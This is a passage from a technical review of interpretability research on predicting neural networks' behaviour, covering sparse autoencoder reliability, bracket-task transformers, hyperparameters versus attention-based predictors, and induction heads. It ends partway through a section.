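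Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. Besides the names task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two bounds, name the country a city is in, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. In the fifth, the model was told to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and a user asked which book a passage came from. The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer but made the model less accurate.

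They compared counterfactual simulation with two kinds of existing method. One used the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The other was a probe they trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives each method's AUROC for one change to each task. For confidence, it gives the best of the four versions they tried.

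| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in Chinese characters | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, with a different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Countries, with the prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, with a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
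| Harry Potter, with a longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was about 14 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on ordinary inputs, and confidence did slightly better on MMLU, but the advantage grew as the inputs became stranger. In one experiment, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country before asking about a third city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and both confidence and simulation reached an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.74, while the AUROC for simulation stayed at 0.93.

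Some of the gain comes from choosing the right activations to probe. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the activations that carry the position, its AUROC for the Chinese names rose from 0.607 to 0.806. But Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affect the answer and still predict errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake.

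The method's main limitation is that someone must already have worked out the mechanism. For MMLU, the researchers knew how the model selects an option but not how it does algebra or law, and the method's lead there was small. Each prediction also requires many extra runs, which is why they did not try the method on a model with 70 billion weights. Their test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, where a model might be right 96 per cent of the time, a much larger share of the warnings would be false.

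Researchers have begun to use internals to predict how well image models will perform. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in vision transformers to choose the best model for unlabelled data and to monitor a model's performance after release.

### Readable features in random networks

Nobody has worked out the mechanism behind most behaviours, so analysts often start by looking through the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If these features show what a network has learned, the autoencoder should give clearly different results for a trained network and one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

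*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) checked this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained autoencoders on the finished models and on copies with random weights. A language model then read passages in which a given feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. To score the explanation, the researchers gave it to a language model along with passages in which some words were marked, and asked whether the marked words fit the explanation.

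In many settings, especially in the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word entered the network as a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that much of the readable structure comes from the text. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a consistent meaning, and a random network can pass its identity along without any training.

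Heap and colleagues criticize the scores for showing only that a person can describe a feature, not that the network learned it. They do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. When they measured how many different words activated each feature, features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, whereas features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

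A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model. On real language models, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of explanations, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. When researchers used the features to edit what the model said about a particular fact, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The editing result is more worrying, because it tests whether features affect behaviour. However, one of these versions was less random than it sounds, because its features had considerable room to learn. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to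 its start.

### Different features from the same model

An autoencoder's features also depend on its own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of each pair as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its match was at least 0.7.

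For a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of about 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders produced more matches, but only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model from different seeds, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

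Many of the features that the autoencoders did not share were easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in a second autoencoder responded to odd characters inside longer words. An analyst who trained only the second autoencoder might never have thought to ask about legal citations.

An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Earlier studies that used it with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 reported that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, and analysts of large models want large dictionaries.

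Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features an autoencoder finds as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a list of everything the model uses. These features are often enough for prediction. If ablating a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected, it doesn't matter much that another autoencoder would have missed it. But an analyst can't rely on a single autoencoder's features to predict everything the model might do.

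### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a tiny network can have several mechanistic explanations that fit perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. A program could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Their example network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

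They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network, using transplants like those of Huang and colleagues. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places.

This matters more for prediction when an explanation has been checked on only some of the possible inputs. XOR has only four inputs, so every explanation that fits all four predicts the network's output equally well. Researchers can check an explanation of a language model on only a tiny share of the model's possible inputs. Two explanations that agree on all the checked inputs may disagree on new ones, so a perfect fit doesn't show which one to trust out of distribution.

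Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if they help people predict or control the network. Those who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test. The pragmatic view is reasonable for prediction, provided that researchers test the explanations on new inputs and not only on the old ones.

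### Patterns that look meaningful

Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Researchers can display these amounts as a grid, called an attention pattern, but the grid alone may not reveal the model's method.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with strings of nested brackets, where "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. A programmer would work out which closing bracket can come next by keeping track of the most recent bracket that is still open. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that focused on that bracket, which suggested that transformers use the same method.

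Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can predict sequences of nested brackets perfectly even when an attention head's pattern shows nothing about the nesting. Once a pair of brackets has opened and closed, it doesn't affect what can come next, so the contributions of the two brackets must balance each other out. For a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, they showed that perfect prediction requires this balance under mild conditions. They also showed that balance is enough if the rest of the network is suitably designed. This requirement puts few limits on where attention goes, and even a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier brackets can meet it.

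As the proof allows, networks that they trained in the standard way were at least 97 per cent accurate even though most lacked the expected pattern and their patterns differed widely. An analyst who looked for the expected pattern and did not find it might have wrongly predicted that these networks would fail.

In the same study, internals did help predict generalisation once the mathematics had shown what to measure. Networks whose brackets balanced more closely tended to generalise better, and training that encouraged balance improved performance on longer strings. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that purely observational measurements can predict how small transformers generalise on a bracket task. Wen and colleagues limit their criticism to methods that examine one component at a time. They add that, because so many solutions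 are possible, understanding transformers requires analysing how training arrives at one of them.

The selective neurons in image classifiers, whose selectivity turned out to be left over from early training, are a similar case. An analyst could still use a cat neuron's activity to predict fairly well whether a picture shows a cat, but would be wrong to infer from this that a network without such neurons would be worse at recognising cats.

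### Why a missing feature proves little

A safety analyst may hope to show that a model has no feature for some worrying property, such as recognising when it is being tested. To measure how many features autoencoders miss, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Some features were common and others rare, as seems to be true in real models, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

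All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71 per cent of their variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a certain feature. Her autoencoder finds 8 per cent of the features that exist and never reports one that doesn't. If it fails to find this one, Bayes's rule gives the chance that the feature exists anyway:

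(0.20 × 0.92) / (0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80) ≈ 0.19

The search has barely changed her estimate. With the best autoencoder, which finds 43 per cent of features, the estimate would fall to about 12 per cent. In a simpler test where all features were equally common, the best autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent, although the other three still found almost none. The recovery rate is probably below average for features that are active only in rare circumstances, which are often the ones that worry safety researchers. Nobody knows the true rates for large language models, and artificial data may be a poor guide to them.

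A feature can also be in the dictionary but fail to activate when it should. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which an autoencoder had one feature for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature could stay inactive on "lion" because the specific one activated instead. An analyst who used the general feature to detect words beginning with L would miss such cases without any warning.

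If the analyst has examples of the property, she can train a probe to detect it directly. But standard probes and the search method that Huang and colleagues used both search for properties represented as directions in the activations. Language models seem to represent some things in other ways, so a negative result from these methods doesn't prove that the property is absent.

### From one checkpoint to the next

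A claim about a mechanism describes one set of weights. According to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2, they usually don't know whether it exists in a larger version, in a copy trained with another seed, or earlier in the same training run. A broad mechanism may persist while the neurons that carry it out change.

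It is also unclear what counts as the same circuit in another model. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, calls this the problem of circuit identity. For example, certain attention heads in one model might link adjectives to their nouns, while heads in a different layer of another model do the same with slightly different side effects. Whether these are the same circuit depends on whether a circuit is defined by its location, its function or both.

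Developers regularly fine-tune and replace their models, which limits how long a prediction remains useful. Huang and colleagues located the position information in layers 9 to 12 of their model. For a new version, they would at least need to check that it is still in those layers, and might need to search again.

### The state of the methods in late 2026

Researchers can now extract features from models with billions of weights, but they have made less progress in showing that those features are the right ones. Barez and colleagues list two known problems with sparse autoencoders, among others: their results vary across random seeds, and the explanations they give are not unique. They write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the serious failures that behavioural tests also handle poorly, and they propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims.

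Several critics have suggested more specific checks. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely compare their results with those from random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random autoencoders as a minimum standard. When two proposed locations for a mechanism do equally well in transplants, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors. This test could help researchers choose between some of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, but only for tasks with enough known right answers to measure how good the predictions are.

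## Do the two together predict better than either alone?

Training settings and internals together probably predict a model's untested behaviour better than either does alone, but no study has measured the gain cleanly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which scored both kinds of evidence on the same small networks.

### Two rules that fit the same data

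The networks read a string of round brackets and answer yes or no. Li and colleagues chose the training strings so that two different rules would give the same answers. Write o(j) for the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) for the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, the rules are:

- Counting rule: answer yes if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting rule: answer yes if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

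You can check a string by hand with a running count that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. The counting rule requires the count to end at zero. The nesting rule also requires that it never fall below zero.

| String | Running count | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes | training |
|)()) | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | no | no | training |
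|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | test only |

Half of the training strings fitted both rules, like the one in the first row, and half fitted neither, like the one in the second. Training included no strings of the third kind, so the data didn't favor either rule. The experimenters kept 1,000 strings of that kind for the test. A network that follows the nesting rule outputs "no" for all of them, while a network that follows the counting rule outputs "yes".

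### What the training settings determined

The 270 networks were transformers with one, two or three layers and either two or four attention heads per layer. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, was either off or set to one of two strengths. The experimenters trained each of the 18 resulting combinations 15 times, pairing each of five seeds for the starting weights with each of three for the order of the data. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the two kinds used in training.

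The networks disagreed on the test strings. Depth had a large effect. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and the others towards counting. The number of heads made no significant difference. Networks that leaned towards nesting rarely followed the rule perfectly. Of all 270 networks, only 28 answered no to at least 90 per cent of the test strings, and three answered no to all of them.

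Much of the remaining variation was due to chance. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could make two networks with otherwise identical settings differ by more than 90 percentage points on the test strings. These two factors had about equal influence.

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay followed neither rule. They answered yes on the test strings whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that fit neither rule. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit left over from early training is suppressed on ordinary strings but not on others. Two findings support this. One-layer networks that ended up counting often went through a stage when their test accuracy matched the shortcut's, and the shortcut never survived in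 networks with weight decay, which tends to prune unused structure. The experimenters didn't isolate the circuit, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, tests on ordinary strings would not reveal the problem, but the training record would at least show that weight decay was off.

### An attention pattern that signals nesting

Each network outputs its answer at a marker that follows the last bracket. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends from that marker to each bracket. They call a position j a violation if o(j) < c(j), meaning the running count there is below zero. In "())())", the violations are positions 3, 5 and 6.

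A head tracks violations on a string if a single threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. Suppose a head gives 0.25 of its attention to each of positions 3, 5 and 6, and 0.05 to each of the other three brackets. A threshold of 0.2 separates the two groups, so the head tracks violations on this string. It would also do so if the two amounts were swapped. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Strings that fit the nesting rule have no violations, so every ordinary string that counts here fits neither rule.

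Most hierarchical heads are of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the final position is a violation, as in "())())", and more to the other positions if it isn't, as in "())(((". Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type, and 8 per cent both.

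A hierarchical head was a good sign that a network followed the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head answered no to more than half of the test strings (a precision of 0.96). High precision is easier to reach when the outcome is common, and only 2 per cent of the two-layer networks leaned clearly towards counting. Of all the networks that answered no to more than half of the strings, 68 per cent had the head (a recall of 0.68). About a third therefore followed the nesting rule without it, which fits the proof by Wen and colleagues that a transformer can handle nested brackets even if its attention is spread evenly.

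Looking for the heads on the test strings instead of ordinary ones made the prediction slightly worse, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53. An analyst who has only ordinary inputs therefore loses no accuracy in this case.

### Settings against internals

Li and colleagues then compared three predictors of whether a network belonged to the cluster that follows the nesting rule. The first was the head rule just described. The second was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fitted to 15 numbers that summarise each network's attention, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of these numbers was defined in terms of violations. The third was a logistic regression on the hyperparameters (depth, number of heads and weight decay).

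They tested the predictors in two ways. For random splits, they fitted on 150 networks and tested on the other 120, and repeated this 50 times. For unseen settings, they held out all 30 networks that shared one combination of depth and weight decay, and fitted on the rest. They could score only the six of nine combinations that contained both nesting and other networks. The table gives the average AUROC.

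| Predictor | Random splits | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Someone who has never looked inside the networks predicts best on random splits. On an unseen setting, that person does little better than guessing, while the analysts who studied attention still predict fairly well.

The order reverses mainly because the two tests measure different things. A random split mixes all the settings, so knowing which settings favour nesting helps a predictor a lot. A third of the networks have one layer and never learn the rule, so anyone who knows the depth can rank them all at the bottom. The hyperparameter predictor has also learned from networks similar to every test network, because on average about 17 of the 30 networks with the same depth and weight decay fall into the fitting set. *Predicting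 Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) raised a similar point about earlier research, noting that networks differing only in their seeds could appear on both sides of a split.

In the unseen-setting test, the 30 networks to be ranked all have the same depth and weight decay. The only hyperparameter that differs among them is the number of heads, which has no significant effect on the rule. The predictor can therefore give the networks at most two different scores, based only on the number of heads, so a result near 0.5 was almost inevitable.

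So the 0.54 is weaker evidence against hyperparameters than it looks. A forecaster could correctly predict that 60 per cent of networks trained in a new way will learn nesting and still score 0.5, because AUROC only measures how well she ranks the networks. A test of her forecast would compare the predicted share with the actual share in each new setting. She might well do badly on that test too, because nesting is most common at two layers rather than increasing steadily with depth, and weight decay has opposite effects at different depths. A simple trend fitted to some settings could easily mislead her about others.

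Predictions from the internals were also worse on unseen settings, probably for a related reason. One-layer networks have no hierarchical heads, so some of the head rule's success on random splits comes from outcomes that depth alone would predict.

Which column matters depends on the decision. The first is more relevant to a developer choosing between recipes. The second is relevant to the water company, because it has two networks from the same recipe and wants to know which one reads the content of an email.

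### Evidence for a joint gain

Internals add something to hyperparameters if they still separate networks whose hyperparameters are the same. In the notation used earlier, with h for the known settings and g(θ) for what an analyst has read from the weights, the condition is

P(y | h, g(θ)) ≠ P(y | h)

The second column of the table is already evidence for this. Within each held-out group, the networks all have the same depth and weight decay, so differences in those settings can't explain a score of 0.73 or 0.75.

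Li and colleagues also compared networks with and without hierarchical heads within each combination of depth and weight decay, leaving out the one-layer networks and one combination in which all the networks leaned towards nesting. In every other combination, the median test accuracy of the networks without heads was no higher than the bottom quartile of those with heads. But the groups are small, and Li and colleagues list a statistically significant difference for only one single combination, three layers with the weaker weight decay. Their other significant results pool several combinations.

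A made-up calculation shows where a joint predictor would be most useful. Suppose a hierarchical head appears in 68 per cent of nesting networks and 5 per cent of the others, whatever the settings. In a setting where 40 per cent of networks learn nesting, Bayes's rule gives

odds with the head = (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.68 / 0.05) ≈ 9.1

which is a probability of about 90 per cent. Without the head, the probability falls to about 18 per cent. In a setting where 90 per cent learn nesting, finding the head raises the probability only to 99 per cent, and failing to find it still leaves 75 per cent. For one-layer networks, the settings have already settled the question. The internals therefore help most when the settings leave the outcome open, and the settings tell the analyst how much a missing head should worry her.

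However, Li and colleagues report no score for a predictor that uses both kinds of evidence. Their results show that internals contain information that the hyperparameters lack, but not that a combined predictor would beat 0.95 on random splits, where there is little room for improvement. On unseen settings, hyperparameters can't help much with the ranking, so the combination might do no better than attention alone. The calculation above also assumes that heads are equally informative in every setting, which still needs checking.

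The experiment also uses only a small part of the training history. A predictor with access to checkpoints could have detected, for example, that networks which settle on nesting often do so long after mastering the ordinary strings.

An older competition scored what internals add in a better way. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited entrants to submit measures that would predict the gap between an image classifier's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. Each measure was computed from the trained classifier and its training data. The organisers grouped classifiers that shared the same values of chosen hyperparameters, such as learning rate and depth. Within each group, they compared pairs of classifiers and calculated how much information the measure's ranking of a pair gave about which had the larger gap. This score, the conditional mutual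 information, is zero if the measure adds nothing to those hyperparameters. The competition used new images from the same source as the training images, but the same score would suit the bracket networks.

### Language models with identical settings

Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions, the task that Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis had used. These models have about 19 million weights each and differ essentially only in their seeds, so hyperparameters can't help rank them. The training sentences again fitted both the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb and the rule of moving the main one.

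The experimenters searched the first three of the six layers for heads that, just before the model begins its question, put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of ordinary sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, and its presence predicted the main-auxiliary rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. In a held-out test, the AUROC was 0.76 for the head and 0.72 for the general attention statistics.

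This supports the bracket result, but less strongly than the figures suggest. Judging by those figures, about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-auxiliary rule, so predicting that rule for every model would have given a precision of about 0.67. It is also unclear what the head tracks, because the main auxiliary in the ordinary sentences is always the first auxiliary. A head that attends to it could be tracking the structure of the sentence or simply the first auxiliary.

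Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from practical use. They knew the rules for both tasks in advance and could train many models to find out which patterns go with which rule. They expect larger models to be harder to analyse this way, because each head plays a smaller role and because nobody knows the possible rules beforehand outside such artificial tasks.

### Later comparisons

Several studies from 2026 combine different sources of evidence, although none makes quite the comparison that is missing from the bracket experiment.

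Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, used a joint predictor on 23,788 short training runs of image classifiers. They gave it four hyperparameters, along with the loss, training accuracy, gradient consistency and weight growth measured over the first five of 15 passes through the data. The predictor explained 92 to 99 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. For one network and dataset, adding the hyperparameters to the loss and accuracy curves cut the typical error from about 7.5 percentage points to 4.0. Adding the gradient and weight measurements instead of the hyperparameters cut it by 2.6 points.

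Naik and colleagues write that these measurements still help once the predictor has the hyperparameters. But the controlled comparison they cite for this left out the hyperparameters, so it can't support the claim. They also didn't train any configuration with more than one seed, so their results don't show how well the measurements distinguish runs with the same settings.

*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) varies only the random seed in its main experiment. Small networks learned to classify handwritten digits as low or high, and a coloured pixel in the corner of each training image revealed the correct answer. During training, many networks began to do much worse on images without the pixel. Monin tried to predict whether this would happen within the next 200 training steps, using only measurements on images with the pixel. The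 test sets were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

Statistics of the network's outputs, such as its confidence, gave an accuracy of 66 per cent on the main test set, and measurements of weights and gradients gave 65 per cent. Together they gave 71 per cent. On two further sets of runs, the combination beat the better source by two points on the first and matched it on the second. Adding the training loss and accuracy raised the results to between 71 and 74 per cent. The joint gain is modest, and it comes from combining crude measurements of a run rather than a training recipe with a mechanism. When Monin applied the full predictor to a different architecture, its accuracy fell to 58 per cent.

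The recent history of a run was more useful than a second source of evidence. With only the current value of each measurement, the predictor raised false alarms in 75 to 82 per cent of its checks on networks that never got worse. With a summary of the last 100 steps, it did so in about 3 per cent.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) used circuits but no training settings. It extracted the circuit that an image classifier uses for each class and compared these circuits across styles of picture. A classifier scored well if its circuit for, say, dogs stayed similar across styles and differed from its circuits for other classes. Over 48 classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on an unfamiliar style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard ways of comparing activations.

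However, the 48 classifiers came from four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation (methods, like weight decay, that discourage overfitting). A predictor given only these choices might also have ranked the classifiers well, as hyperparameters did on the random splits of bracket networks. Without that baseline, the result doesn't show how much the circuits add to what the training choices already predict.

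A fair test would use one prediction method throughout and change only its inputs. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, comparing descriptions of the data and model available before the run, signals from early in the run, and both together. A similar experiment on the bracket networks would need little new training, since Li and colleagues have released all 270 of them.

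Access to a model's internals does not always improve predictions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools may have failed to extract useful information from the activations, or the transcript may already have contained most of it.

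### A head that works against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule or only predict it. They made every head in a network pay equal attention to all earlier symbols, which removes any tracking of violations, and measured how the network's answers changed.

Removing the heads' attention patterns lowered nesting accuracy, as expected, in networks whose heads detected violations on the test strings, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. This happened even though the two types of head indicated about equally well that a network followed the nesting rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

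The sign-matching heads are probably not vestigial, because they are more common in networks with weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that they may be by-products of learning the nesting rule, or that they work properly on ordinary strings but malfunction on the test strings.

The result holds only when the heads are classified by what they do on the test strings. When the experimenters classified them by what they do on ordinary strings, as in the head rule, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings switch to favouring violations on the test strings. An analyst with only ordinary strings can therefore use a sign-matching head to predict the nesting rule, but she can't tell whether that head will support or undermine the rule on unusual strings.

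Ablation on ordinary strings would not help her much either. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, even in networks where it changed the answers to the test strings a lot. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, which may be low partly because ordinary accuracy changed so little. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. Under either explanation, a component that seems unnecessary in ordinary tests may still matter elsewhere. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect on either kind of sentence.

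### Is prediction without a cause understanding?

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability should be judged partly by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs, and that a pattern can predict well without being part of the mechanism. They compare this to the finding in genetics that people with red hair respond differently to painkillers. Hair colour doesn't cause the difference, but a doctor can still use it to predict how a patient will respond. Philosophers of science call this view instrumentalism, which holds that a theory should predict what we observe, whether or not the things it describes are real.

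Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for causal evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question. If a language model refuses harmful requests, a researcher on the first rung asks whether some activation is correlated with refusal. On the second, she changes the activation and checks whether the model refuses more or less often. On the third, she asks whether the model would still have answered a particular harmful request if the activation had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one. Even a successful intervention shows only that the change works under the conditions tested, and the change may fail against a new kind of jailbreak.

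The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues accept that correlations can predict, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their heads are the mechanism. Anyone who wants to change a model needs causal evidence. For example, an engineer who removed the sign-matching heads to discourage nesting would have increased it instead. The two groups disagree about when a prediction will hold in new cases. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which it should, while Li and colleagues reply that causal findings often fail to hold in new cases too.

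Hierarchical heads predict nesting because the same kind of training tends to produce both, so the correlation describes a population of networks rather than any single network. It may disappear if a developer changes the architecture or the data, and it would be especially fragile if the developer trained networks to have or avoid such heads. An analyst who relies on such a correlation therefore has to know enough about the new model's training history to tell that it came from a similar enough process.

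Someone making this prediction also needs many networks whose rules she already knows. Li and colleagues used such a set to learn what the heads indicate, but a company with one large model doesn't have one. The causal method of Huang and colleagues can get its evidence from a single model, but only when the mechanism is already known.

Prediction can also help decide between causal explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation system in which a component could be tracking gender directly or using a person's profession as a stand-in for it. Both explanations can be reproducible, but they imply different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so testing the system on those inputs can show which one to act on.

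Knowing which rule a network follows is a kind of understanding, even without knowing how the network carries it out. But successful prediction isn't enough to establish that understanding. The 15 general attention statistics have nothing to do with nesting, yet they predicted the bracket networks' rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The heads have a different advantage, because a person can see why they might be associated with nesting and so can think of cases where they might not be.

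## What does watching a mechanism form during training add?

Checkpoints show when a mechanism appears and what else changes in the model at that time. Experimenters can then alter the training run to test whether the two are connected. So far, this work has done more to explain models than to forecast them. The main exception is a theory about small networks that do arithmetic, which correctly predicted a previously unreported collapse in performance.

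### Induction heads

Suppose a language model reads A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. A model that can use repetition will predict C. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the circuit that does this, which consists of two attention heads in different layers:

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now carries the information "preceded by B".
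2. The head in the later layer, the induction head, starts from the current token, which is the second B. It searches for an earlier position marked "preceded by B", finds C, and makes the model more likely to output C.

Induction heads work whatever the tokens are, so Olsson and colleagues identified them by giving models the same random sequence of tokens twice. They looked for heads that attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made the model more likely to repeat it.

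Induction is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of its input to predict later ones without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier late tokens are to predict than early ones:

score = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token)

The score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, it was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, a score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

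Induction heads formed in the same window of training, and the loss curve had a small bump there. The models' predictions also changed as you would expect from induction heads. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

### Changing when the circuit forms

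Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that models might learn at this point in training to combine layers in general, which could produce induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning at once. They also had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so the match in timing is rough.

Ablation provides some causal evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. But ablating a finished model shows only that the model now depends on a component, not that the ability arose because the component formed. The rest of the network may have come to rely on the component later.

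To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed how easily the circuit could form. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier one. In the modified models, the key for position j was a mixture of the original keys for that position and the one before it:

k̃ⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. If s is 0.5, half of the key for C comes from B, so one head can search for "preceded by B" without relying on an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues called this a smeared key.

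Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning. If induction heads are its main source, smeared keys should allow one-layer models to develop it. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop it, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

The one-layer result also weakens the rival explanation, because a model with one attention layer has no other attention layers to combine it with. The result is less informative about large models. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms as well. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

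### What happens to induction heads later

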